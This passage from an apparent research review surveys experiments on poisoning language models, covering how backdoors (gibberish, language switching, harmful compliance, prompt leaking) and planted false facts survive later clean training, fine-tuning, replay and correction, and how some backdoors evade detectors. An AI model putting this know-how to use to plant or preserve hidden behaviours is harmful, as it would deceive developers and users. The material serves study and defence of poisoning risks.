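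Varied wording slowed the loss to 21% per tenfold increase and moved the estimated zero point to about 230 billion tokens. A false claim that enters a dataset in several phrasings may therefore last longer than one repeated word for word. Deduplication would also be more likely to remove the exact copies. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimated zero point came dozens of times earlier, measured in tokens.

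Chang and colleagues also suggest that a model learns a fact only if it is trained on it again before the gain from the last exposure has faded. If so, the effect of a poisoned entry in an old dump that developers replay at each update could build up, even if the effect of a single exposure would have faded. Consistent with this, Bordt and colleagues found that models overfitted most to questions repeated throughout training, even compared with questions seen near the end.

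### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured forgetting against an unusually close control, the official training run of OLMo 2 1B, a newer and smaller model. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with chosen documents. They matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair at random.

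Training on a document raised its log-probability, which then fell back. Between 1,000 and 2,000 updates later, the model still had 68% of the peak effect on average. The share was down to 39% at 4,000 to 6,000 updates and to 19% at 12,000 to 16,000. Calculated from the middle of each range, the half-life was about 4,400 updates at first and about 8,700 later, so the decay again slowed. The falling learning rate probably explains part of the slowdown, and only documents inserted early enough could contribute to the last figure. The true shares are also somewhat lower, because the first measurement came on average 495 updates after the insertion, when some forgetting had already happened.

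Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had a peak effect of 0.0843 (in natural-log units per token), and 21% of that remained in the finished model. Documents inserted after update 20,000 had a peak effect of only 0.0217, because the learning rate was lower by then, but 82% of it remained. Both groups ended at about 0.018, so an auditor with only the final weights could conclude that the effect of the early documents had not faded at all.

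The official post-training, which turns the model into a chatbot, left 89% of the average effect in place. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. However, Banaei and colleagues found that the new run also raised the log-probability by 0.0421 for arXiv papers that neither run had trained on. The effect of inserting a particular arXiv paper was smaller, at 0.0232. Without the paired documents, they would have mistaken much of the general shift for the effect of a single insertion.

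Other recent papers report forgetting curves of roughly the same shape. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the loss on an inserted batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, probably because the optimiser keeps applying part of each update for a while. The model then forgot the batch slowly and continuously. In *Hubble* (2025), memorisation of passages inserted 256 times peaked when the insertions ended and then declined. *FOREVER* (2026) reports that forgetting was about seven times faster in the early stages than in the later ones.

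Averages can hide how irregularly a model learns individual facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes models that repeatedly gained and lost knowledge about the same subjects over several passes through the training text. A single correct answer after an update is therefore weak evidence that the repair will last, at least if the poisoned text is still in the data.

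A model can lose facts faster when it is trained on other new facts. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned twenty facts one at a time, and by the end it answered fewer than half of the questions about earlier facts correctly, even with the varied examples that improved retention. For direct edits to the weights, *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines half-life as the number of later edits, rather than training steps, after which accuracy on an edited fact falls to half its initial level. None of these experiments planted a behaviour that depended on a trigger absent from later text, so they do not test the quadratic model's prediction for backdoors.

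### When the attacker keeps returning

The forgetting curves apply when the poisoning stops. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) analyses an attacker who can poison a feed repeatedly. It models updating as training on a series of datasets, called tasks. At each task, the developer chooses new weights that minimise the loss on the current data plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. The penalty can be larger for some directions of movement than for others.

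They describe the conflict as a zero-sum game. The attacker, who knows the model and the current data, alters some of the datasets to maximize the model's total error across all tasks so far, and the defender sets the penalties to minimize it. The attacker wants general damage, not a backdoor or one false fact.

Their equations for linear regression also support the earlier prediction in a different way. In a single direction, each clean task multiplies the average error by *h*/(γ + *h*), where *h* is the penalty and γ measures how strongly the task's data exercise that direction. With *h* = 1, the half-life is one task for γ = 1 and about 690 tasks for γ = 0.001. For γ = 0, the factor is 1, so the error stays. Raising *h* to 9 would leave 90% of the error after each task even for γ = 1, because a penalty that protects true facts from being forgotten also protects false ones.

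Hu and Duan prove that in some cases no choice of penalties can guarantee that the error goes to zero. One such case is when an attacker poisons a fixed share of tasks and consistently pushes the data in one direction. Their proof only requires a model that estimates a single number. Say the true value is 10, the model starts at 0 and the attacker adds 2 to every observation. A defender who always moves halfway to the observed value goes to 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25, approaching 12. A more cautious defender may stop short of 12, but only by keeping some of the model's initial error, and cannot know that the true value is 10.

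The other case is noise with mean zero and a variance that grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. Averaging over *T* tasks divides the variance by at most *T*, so the noise never averages out.

The abstract's description of this limit, "no defense succeeds", is broader than the theorem, which covers only methods based on such penalties and shows that some cases are hard, not that all are. In the proof, the attacker poisons every task. If an attacker shifts every observation by the same amount, no method can find the true value without outside information, so a developer with even one trusted source is in a better position.

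The limit does apply to a false date that nobody reverts, because every new snapshot then contains 1926 and further updates reinforce the error. After a revert, only a few past snapshots are poisoned, and Hu and Duan can guarantee recovery when the number of poisoned tasks is fixed. Their penalties give all past tasks roughly equal weight, so one poisoned task among 100 similar ones still has about 1% of the influence. This influence falls in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is the total number of tasks, which is much slower than exponential decay. Their bound on the final error is proportional to *K*²/*T* for *K* poisoned tasks, so with twice as many poisoned tasks, keeping the same bound would take four times as many tasks in total.

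That guarantee also requires a check on each update. A sudden large change in the weights could come from a poisoned task or from a clean task that corrects earlier poison. Hu and Duan therefore compute a score from the last two updates that cancels out the influence of everything before them. If the score is far above its recent average, the developer discards both updates and restores the earlier weights, because the developer cannot tell from the score which one was poisoned. This also discards any true corrections in those updates.

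They tested the check on image classifiers, with 10 of 100 tasks poisoned. It detected every attack, and accuracy on one of the two datasets stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Without the check, accuracy on that dataset had looked stable enough to hide the attacks. But one wrong date in a web crawl would change the weights far less than an attack on a whole task. The full method also stores about 3*p*² numbers for a model with *p* weights, or 3 × 10¹⁸ for a billion weights, though an approximation reduces this to a multiple of *p*.

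The formal guarantee covers fewer cases than the tests. It assumes linear regression, an attacker who changes only the labels, and a correct answer that stays the same across tasks. Facts in an encyclopedia do change, so legitimate updates would sometimes look like attacks. The guarantee also assumes that enough tasks include data along every direction of the input space; otherwise the error would not disappear even without an attacker. This assumption fails for a backdoor whose trigger never appears in clean data.

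Hu and Duan derive a different defence for frequent attacks with limited, zero-mean noise. It adjusts the penalties in the directions where the noise would do most damage, and they prove that in a special case the error falls faster than with the standard penalties. In their tests, a method that replays stored examples performed worse than penalty-based methods against such noise. It performed better than the standard penalties against occasional shifted attacks, because the stored examples were clean and pulled the model back. A developer who replays old web dumps gets that benefit only if the dumps don't contain the poisoned entry.

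## Experiments on backdoors and what later clean training removes

If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in clean text, the quadratic model predicts that clean training could leave the backdoor in place indefinitely. But in experiments, most ordinary backdoors have weakened during clean training, and some have almost disappeared. A few that researchers designed to last have barely weakened. How much a backdoor weakens depends mainly on what the attacker controlled, how long the clean training lasted, how closely the clean data resembled the poisoned data, and whether the update method protected what the model had already learned.

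### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents are enough by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computation efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. To teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text.

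The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output. A rise of 50 already meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

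These runs included almost no clean training after the poison, so they could not have shown that 250 documents damage a model permanently, though popular accounts sometimes interpret them that way. When 250 documents are placed at random, on average only 0.4% of the run remains after the last one. Souly and colleagues suggest that further clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings, and they ran separate experiments on this.

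### Clean pre-training after the poison stops

Souly and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, an open language model whose developers published saved states from throughout its training. They resumed training from the state saved at step 71,000 of 143,000 and added poisoned text until the model switched from English to German after nearly every trigger. They then trained it on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

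The attack success rate fell slowly, and its decline depended on how the researchers had spread the poison over the batches, the groups of texts that a model processes in one step. They varied the share of poisoned texts in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth). They followed three of these mixtures through clean training, all starting with a success rate near 100%. One mixture's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The researchers published the declines as curves without giving the numbers, and did not want to infer a pattern from three runs, but the curves do show that a backdoor's initial success rate does not predict how long it will last.

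In another run, they poisoned the model near the end of the original schedule, training it on five fully poisoned batches at step 142,000 and then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, much as Chang and colleagues found for injected facts, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end.

These tests were short, with 1,700 steps covering about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2% of the model's full training (each Pythia step covers 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens). The learning rate was also at its lowest in the run that began at step 142,000, so a later update with a higher rate might remove more of the backdoor in the same number of steps.

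Weight decay may explain part of the decline in these runs. The backdoor probably also relied on weights used for ordinary text, such as those that determine the output language, and clean training keeps adjusting these shared weights.

Clean training removed the backdoor's side effects sooner than the backdoor itself. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German even after phrases that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this during clean training, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident. After the 995 clean steps, the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

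### Clean fine-tuning

Longer clean training removed more of the backdoor in an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, then continued training it on ordinary instructions. After 100,000 of these harmless examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. They report this as 32,000 steps, but at their stated batch size of 32, 100,000 examples would take about 3,100 steps.

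This kind of fine-tuning can also harm a model. In a smaller run, fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned examples lowered Llama's score on an easy science test from 95% to 50%, partly because the model no longer replied with the letter of the chosen answer. Long fine-tuning to remove an unknown backdoor might therefore damage the model's other abilities too. Part of the fall in the success rate may also have come from such general changes rather than from a weaker link between the trigger and the behaviour.

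Twenty poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning left a backdoor that still worked when fine-tuning finished, but placing the same number at the end did not produce one. Clean fine-tuning had therefore made the model harder to poison without fully undoing earlier poisoning. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. The protection was limited, since 100 poisoned examples at the end were very effective at a constant learning rate. Souly and colleagues also found no such protection in pre-training, where Pythia needed about four fully poisoned batches whether it had already trained for 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 steps.

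### Which pre-training attacks survived post-training

Two years before the latest of these studies, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data survive when developers turn a model into a chatbot. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the data for a full OLMo run. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to prefer the better of two answers. With 0.1% of the pre-training tokens poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards.

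| Aim of the attack | Result after post-training |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Up to 100% of prompts with the trigger produced gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | Larger poisoned models leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| False or biased comparisons, with no trigger | Models favoured the attacker's choice more often than unpoisoned models did |

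They also tried the gibberish attack at lower rates. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%. That lowest effective rate is a million tokens out of 100 billion, similar to the roughly 420,000 tokens in the later experiment's 250 documents.

Zhang and colleagues could not measure most of the attacks before post-training, because they wrote the poison as conversations and the models could not yet hold a conversation. Their results therefore show how much of each attack remained after post-training, but not how much post-training removed. They also placed the poison at random throughout pre-training, so the models did not train on a long stretch of clean data before post-training began.

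The harmful-request backdoor probably did worst because safety training teaches a model to respond safely to harmful requests, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants, even though the safety data don't contain the trigger. Ordinary post-training data contain nothing comparable to discourage gibberish after an unknown phrase.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that their briefly trained models may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often produced broken text, while the unpoisoned ones did not. So the trigger still had an effect that a developer who looked only at the rate of unsafe answers would have missed.

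They contrast their result with the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors did survive safety training, particularly in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pre-training. The two results may differ because of how the backdoor was planted, the size of the model or the kind of safety training, and neither experiment separates the effects of these factors.

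Souly and colleagues later tested how well contradictory data remove a backdoor. Their backdoor made a model switch to German, so they fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, without the trigger. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples over 250 steps brought it almost to zero. Clean pre-training had removed only part of the backdoor in 1,700 steps, although the learning rates and batch sizes differed.

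This is closer to truthful correction than to clean continuation, because the new examples oppose the unwanted behaviour. The developer has to know what the trigger makes the model do, but not what the trigger is. The training may also have taught the models to avoid German altogether, which would lower the success rate even if the trigger still had some influence. Asking a corrected model to translate a sentence into German would help to show whether this had happened.

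### Backdoors designed to survive updates

An attacker who publishes a whole model has more ways to make a backdoor last than one who adds text to a web page. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who plants a backdoor in an open model before release and has no influence on the model afterwards. The experiments used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. On normal prompts the models classified sentences as positive or negative, but when the prompt contained the trigger, they replied that they could not answer.

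They then updated the models twice, as an unsuspecting user might. The first update used clean examples of the same sentiment task. The second used mathematics and programming problems, mixed with some of the clean sentiment examples. The table gives the attack success rates for the two larger models.

| Type of backdoor | Model | At release | After the sentiment update | After the mathematics and programming update |
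|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare tokens | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger chosen for initial success | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Direct edit to the weights | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Designed to last | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

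The fixed trigger almost stopped working after a single clean update. It was more persistent in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the sentiment update lowered its success rate only from 100% to 70%. The backdoor designed to last still worked on 99% of prompts in that model after both updates.

A backdoor can become more effective again after a second clean update. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the success rate of the trigger chosen for initial success fell to 4% after the first update and rose to 17% after the second. All the success rates are whole percentages, which suggests about a hundred test prompts for each, but a 13-point difference would be unusually large for chance alone. A developer who finds almost no sign of a backdoor after one update should therefore test again after the next.

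Cui and colleagues define persistence as the final success rate divided by the initial one, and their abstract's claim of more than 99% refers to this ratio. The direct weight edits also had nearly 100% persistence in the two larger models, although they worked on only about half of the prompts. The ratio is useful for studying decay, but the success rate is a better measure of the danger to users.

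They think the backdoor lasts because learning the clean task and learning the backdoor change the model in similar ways, so practice on the clean task helps maintain the backdoor. This mechanism differs from the flat direction in the quadratic model. It also means that clean data from the same subject can be the wrong remedy. The backdoor remained at 100% when they trained the model on a more detailed sentiment task, and they got the same result for a backdoor planted in mathematics problems.

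Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, reached a similar conclusion, mostly using image classifiers. They trained each classifier on a series of five or ten tasks, usually planted the backdoor during the first, and tested six methods meant to keep a model from forgetting earlier tasks. Three known types of backdoor weakened over the series. In example pictures, the model's attention moved from the trigger back to the object, and it gave the right label again by the second, third or fourth task.

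Guo and colleagues conclude from this that existing backdoors are ineffective against models that keep learning, which seems too strong. With one update method, the three existing backdoors had average success rates of 73–75% over the five tasks. A backdoor that worked perfectly for two tasks and then failed completely would average 40%. The existing backdoors must therefore have kept working on many images even late in the series.

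Their own backdoors had success rates from 82% to 95% across 36 combinations of dataset, network and update method. In one test, they trained a BERT-based classifier on ten pairs of newsgroup topics. The success rate averaged 93.4% and was lowest, at 85%, after the last pair. When they planted the backdoor at different points in a series, its success rate typically fell by up to two percentage points per task. This loss is slow, but a model in use may go through many more than ten updates.

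In one version of the attack, the attacker tampers with the code that the developer uses for every task. The later training is not clean, because the altered code keeps reinforcing the backdoor. In the other version, the attacker controls the training for a single task, and the developer trains normally afterward. Only the second version shows what remains of the backdoor after clean training, and even there the attacker does much more than supply data.

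An attacker who edits an encyclopedia has neither kind of access. The near-perfect persistence in these two studies is a warning mainly for developers who download models or training code from strangers and then update them. The Pythia runs are a closer match for poisoned entries in a feed, although Souly and colleagues used much denser poison in them than a web crawl would probably contain. None of these experiments tests whether someone who can only add text to a feed could make a backdoor last as long as the specially designed ones.

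### Detecting a backdoor that training has left

Cui and colleagues also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity for signs of a trigger. It flagged 99% of prompts with the trigger and 10% of those without. If one prompt in a thousand contained the trigger, the detector would raise about a hundred false alarms for each trigger it caught. The backdoor also stays in the weights, so the developer has to keep the detector running after every update.

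Guo and colleagues tested two defences for image classifiers against a backdoor they had adapted to each defence in advance. The first defence looks for a small region of the image that controls the model's answer, and the second searches for possible triggers and retrains the model to ignore them. The defences reduced the backdoor's success rate by only 0.56% and 2.2% respectively, and lowered normal accuracy by 2.4% and 4.8%. The results show that an attacker who knows the defence can get around it, but not how well the defences work against an attacker who doesn't.

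### When protecting old knowledge protects the backdoor

Cui and colleagues compared three ways to apply the mathematics and programming update to a Qwen2.5-1.5B model containing the backdoor designed to last. Two of these methods protect what the model has already learned.

| Update method | Attack success rate | Sentiment accuracy | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train all weights on the new tasks only | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
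| Also replay clean sentiment examples | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Freeze part of the model | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

The claim of more than 99% persistence thus depends partly on the update method. When the developer trained only on new tasks, the backdoor's success rate fell by a third, but the model's accuracy on sentiment also fell by more than 13 points from 94.3%. Replay restored some of that accuracy and the backdoor's full success rate, even though the replayed examples were clean and lacked the trigger.

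When developers refresh a model from web crawls with replay, as in Li and colleagues' recipes, the replay might preserve a backdoor even after they have deleted every copy of the poisoned entry from the stored data. The evidence is one comparison on one small model, with a backdoor designed to benefit from clean training, so the effect could be much weaker for an ordinary backdoor.

Replay had the opposite effect in a study of general damage. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, examined an attacker who can poison only one task in a series and cannot see the model or the other tasks. The attack distorted the training images, for example by blurring them, without adding a trigger or changing the correct labels.

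Pawlak and colleagues trained a classifier on ten classes of object in five tasks of two, and distorted the images of one of the two classes in the third task. After all five tasks, overall accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 60.5% for a classifier trained without the poison. Accuracy on the last two tasks, which were clean, was 50.2% instead of 63.9%, so the poison also harmed what the model learned later. When they trained a classifier on all ten classes at once, the same poison hardly affected the other classes.

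Training on two clean tasks did not repair the poisoned task, although the accuracy gap between the poisoned model and the control narrowed from 21.4 points to 8.3. The poisoned model's accuracy on that task fell from 45.8% just after the poisoning to 41.9%. The gap narrowed because the control forgot even more, dropping from 67.2% to 50.2%. Looking only at the gap could therefore mislead readers into seeing a partial recovery.

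The damage depended heavily on the method used to limit forgetting. With another method, the same attack lowered overall accuracy by only 3.4 points, though that method reached just 18.2% without any poison. When Pawlak and colleagues raised the penalty on forgetting tenfold, the loss on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1 and the loss on later ones shrank from 12.6 to 7.4. A stronger penalty makes the model change less in response to poison, but it also preserves more of what the model learned earlier, so there is more for poison to erase.

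Stored clean examples weakened this attack because they contradicted the damage, much as in Hu and Duan's tests. In the sentiment experiment, the replayed examples did not contradict the backdoor, because it had no effect without the trigger. Replaying clean examples is therefore a sensible defence against general damage, but a developer cannot count on it to remove a hidden behaviour.

Pawlak and colleagues also had to poison a large part of the task. Distorting every image in half the task's classes was much more effective than distorting 80% of those images. A single false page would be a far smaller share of a web crawl, so this experiment is more relevant to a developer who receives a whole batch of data from one outside supplier.

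Checking accuracy on held-out examples does not reliably reveal such a batch, because the developer normally takes those examples from the same delivery. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the model before each task, measuring how much its internal activity changes during training, and comparing this with the change for a task known to be clean. If the change is too large, the developer restores the saved weights and skips the task. Hu and Duan's check is similar but discards two tasks instead of one.

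The check caught 80% of attacks that distorted every class and 60% of those that distorted half. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% and 86.2% respectively, but 92% of the test tasks were clean, so a check that never raised an alarm would have been 92% accurate. If both accuracy figures come from that mix of tasks, the check wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean tasks in the first case and 12% in the second. Roughly half of its alarms in the first case and two-thirds in the second were therefore false, and the developer loses a clean update with each false alarm.

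## Experiments on false facts and what training on the truth repairs

Ordinary text can contradict a false fact but not a backdoor. In experiments so far, training on the truth quickly restored correct answers to direct questions. It did not always restore everything else, and in one case it made a model worse at using the facts it had just relearned.

### How false facts take hold

Churina and colleagues continued pre-training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 facts. They gave each fact a plausible false alternative, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal, and presented it in the styles of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic writing. They varied the share of passages that contained the false version.

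| Share of passages that were false | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and about 64% at most |

The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35%, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. According to the paper's abstract, poisoning rates of 50–100% flip over 55% of responses, but the true figure at 50% poisoning is about 30%.

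The 10% is a share of a corpus that contained only passages about these facts. Training took about 12,000 steps of four passages each, or roughly 920 passages per fact, so even the lowest setting included about 90 false passages per fact. A single bad article would supply far fewer. At that setting, with nine true passages for every false one, fewer than a tenth of the answers were false, which also shows the effect of including true statements in the same update.

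Answers tended to flip abruptly after long stable periods. When all the passages were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues equate this to roughly 100,000 tokens, but at their stated 1,024 tokens per step it would be about a million. The abruptness may partly come from the measure. The preferred answer flips when ΔLL, the margin between the true and false answers, passes zero, even if ΔLL has been falling steadily.

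Early in training, the models could also justify the false facts fluently. One explained that helium has atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains four protons. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian, correct answers also became rarer, but more of the wrong answers were unclear and fewer gave the planted falsehood.

They also report severe damage to commonsense reasoning, but the false facts may not have caused it. On the HellaSwag test, the original 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.53, and the poisoned versions averaged 0.12 to 0.16 less. A control trained for as long without the poison lost 0.15 to 0.17 by its later checkpoints. For this model, the narrow training text alone seems to explain the loss.

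### Why patching is a diagnosis and not a repair

Churina and colleagues used activation patching to locate the false answers inside the network. They gave the same question to a clean model and a poisoned one, and copied the clean model's internal activity at one layer, at the end of the question, into the poisoned model. The poisoned model then completed the calculation. They counted a fact as rescued if the true answer then scored at least as high as the false one. Patching rescued up to 56.8% of the poisoned facts and worked best in the late layers.

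Patching in activity from a clean model does not repair the poisoned model, because the weights stay the same and the next user gets the false answer again. It also requires running the clean model on the same question first, and a developer who had a clean model could use that one instead. Even when the patch restores the true answer, this does not prove that the poisoned model still stores the fact. Near the last layer, the copied activity already largely determines the next word, so the patch may do little more than carry over the clean model's answer.

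Churina and colleagues write that strongly preferred false answers were harder to rescue. However, they report negative correlations (−0.58 and −0.74) between a fact's original margin and its gain from patching, so gains tended to be larger where the false answer was stronger. Even a larger gain may be too small to bring the true answer up to the level of the false one.

An earlier abstract by Churina and colleagues listed "reversibility with clean data" among the things they would measure, and mentioned ongoing work on ways to reverse the flips. The February 2026 version does not report a reversibility test. It includes a control model trained without poison from the start, but no poisoned model later trained on clean text.

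### A bias that mostly faded during instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues measured what later training removes, though for a bias rather than a false fact. They trained models from scratch on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company or brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on unpoisoned chat and safety examples. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's choice. The table gives the increase in this score over unpoisoned models of the same size, with poison making up 0.1% of the pre-training tokens.

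| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the bias kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The two largest models kept less than 15% of the bias. With a tenth as much poison, they kept about 15% and 18%. The remaining effects are too small to rank, since the 709-million-parameter model ended up with less bias at a poison rate of 0.1% than at 0.001%. Each score also depends on only twenty held-out questions for each of three pairs of companies.

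Some of the drop may be due to a change in question format. Graf and colleagues tested each model in the same format as its poison before fine-tuning, and in a chat format afterwards. When the poison was plain text without labels such as "Q" and "A", the largest model showed no bias after fine-tuning, while the smallest kept half of its bias. Encyclopedia articles look more like the plain version, so this result is mildly reassuring about the risk from a poisoned article. But post-training does not always remove the effect of such comparisons from large models. Zhang and colleagues still found an effect afterwards in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

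### A guessing game that puts facts to use

A model can state a fact without using it, and can also be influenced by a falsehood it does not state. *Misinformation without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested both possibilities with a game in which a model's choice depends on its knowledge of capitals.

Each board shows eight cities, including a country's true capital and the false one from the poisoned text. The model answers seven true-or-false questions without seeing the board. Each question asks whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the seven answers. Any two cities on the board have different correct answers to four of the seven questions, so a single mistake cannot change the choice. The right city still fits six answers, and every other city fits at most four. The choice moves from Paris to Berlin, for example, only if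 the model gives Berlin's answer to at least three of the four questions that separate them, or to two if a tie-break favors Berlin. Picking a city at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

Each poisoned model had a matched control, which trained on the same text in the same order except that the added statements named the true capital. A second control repeated the truthful training with a different random seed, to show how often two clean models disagree by chance. None of the training text mentioned the game.

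Tian and Rizoiu tested eight models, from 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, after training them on 1,000 false statements for each target country. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, the rule picked the false capital on only 2.7–21.3% of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for the matched controls.

Accuracy in the game fell by more than those false choices explain. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy was 61.7%, which was 26.4 points below its control's 88.1%, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. Most of the other errors were choices of different cities on the board. A model that answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin can produce a pattern that fits Madrid best. Counting only choices of the false capital would have missed these errors.

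The form of the question also mattered in a simpler test, in which Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter models for the currency or continent of a country's capital. The models gave the false city's currency or continent on 63 of 231 questions when they had to name the capital first, but only once when they had to give the final answer alone.

This uneven spread may be partly because the poison used only five sentence patterns, each repeated many times. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of teaching a model an invented fact. After training on one repeated statement, models often recited the fact when the question required them to apply it. The share of answers that stated the fact was 26–28 points higher than the share that used it correctly. After training on 24 varied examples, the difference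 was 3–4 points. An attacker who wrote about a false capital in many different ways might therefore influence more decisions than this game suggests.

Answering a direct question correctly did not rule out an effect either. With half as many false statements, Qwen2.5-0.5B still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but its lead in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token. Those 15 cases also accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. Clean models differ from each other in this way too, but on only about three boards.

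Broad exams were no better at revealing the poison. A poisoned Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, but the model given matched truthful training lost 4.1 points.

### Clean training that left the false capitals in place

Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B models for another 2,048 updates, or about 2.1 million tokens, on clean text that did not mention the target countries. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, and it rose in all three runs.

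This text differed greatly from a normal update because it consisted of 120 geography statements, repeated many times. This training may have taught the model to begin its answers with a city name, which would raise the count without strengthening the false fact. Even so, a quick repair seems unlikely, since the true capital scored higher in only 14 of the 165 direct comparisons afterwards.

Training on new text worked little better in smaller tests. Tian and Rizoiu trained one poisoned Llama-3.1-8B and one poisoned Gemma-2-9B on 128,000 tokens of new background text, then on 512,000 tokens that did not mention the targets. The models still gave 11 and 12 false capitals out of 12.

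The bias that Graf and colleagues planted faded much more, but they used far less poison (at most 0.1% of tokens, compared with about 35% in Tian and Rizoiu's main experiment). The clean training in the capital experiments was also short, at a few million tokens. Chang and colleagues' forgetting curves for invented facts would reach zero only after a hundred billion tokens or more, so such short training could not be expected to remove a heavily repeated falsehood.

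A model may stop giving a wrong answer but keep most of the effect of learning it. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues with twenty invented facts, there were 54 cases in which the model later failed every question about an earlier fact. In those cases, a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's log-probability remained.

The wording of later text strongly affected how well the model retained an earlier fact. After O'Neill and colleagues taught it ten more facts as repeated statements, the model answered only 8–9% of questions about the first fact correctly. When they taught the ten facts with varied examples, it answered 44–48% correctly. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. If the same is true of poison, an update with varied text would preserve both true and false facts.

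### What correction restores and what it can break

Training on the truth restored direct answers much more effectively than clean continuation. In two studies, Tian and Rizoiu gave poisoned and clean versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B the same 2,048 updates on statements of the true capitals. In the replacement study, the false statements had replaced every true statement about the target countries. In the addition study, the poisoned text kept 465 true statements per country alongside the 1,000 false ones.

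| | Replacement study | Addition study |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons that favoured the truth after correction | 96.4–100% | 98.8% |
| Poisoned models' game accuracy before correction | 81.1–93.5% | 88.8% |
| Poisoned models' game accuracy after correction | 10.8% | 82.7% |
| Clean models' game accuracy after the same training | 88.4% | above the poisoned models' in some runs and below it in others |

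In the replacement study, the poisoned models still played the game well before they were corrected. After the correction, they passed the factual test but played slightly worse than chance. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions that depend on it. The models' accuracy before the correction suggests instead that their decisions needed little repair and got much worse during the correction.

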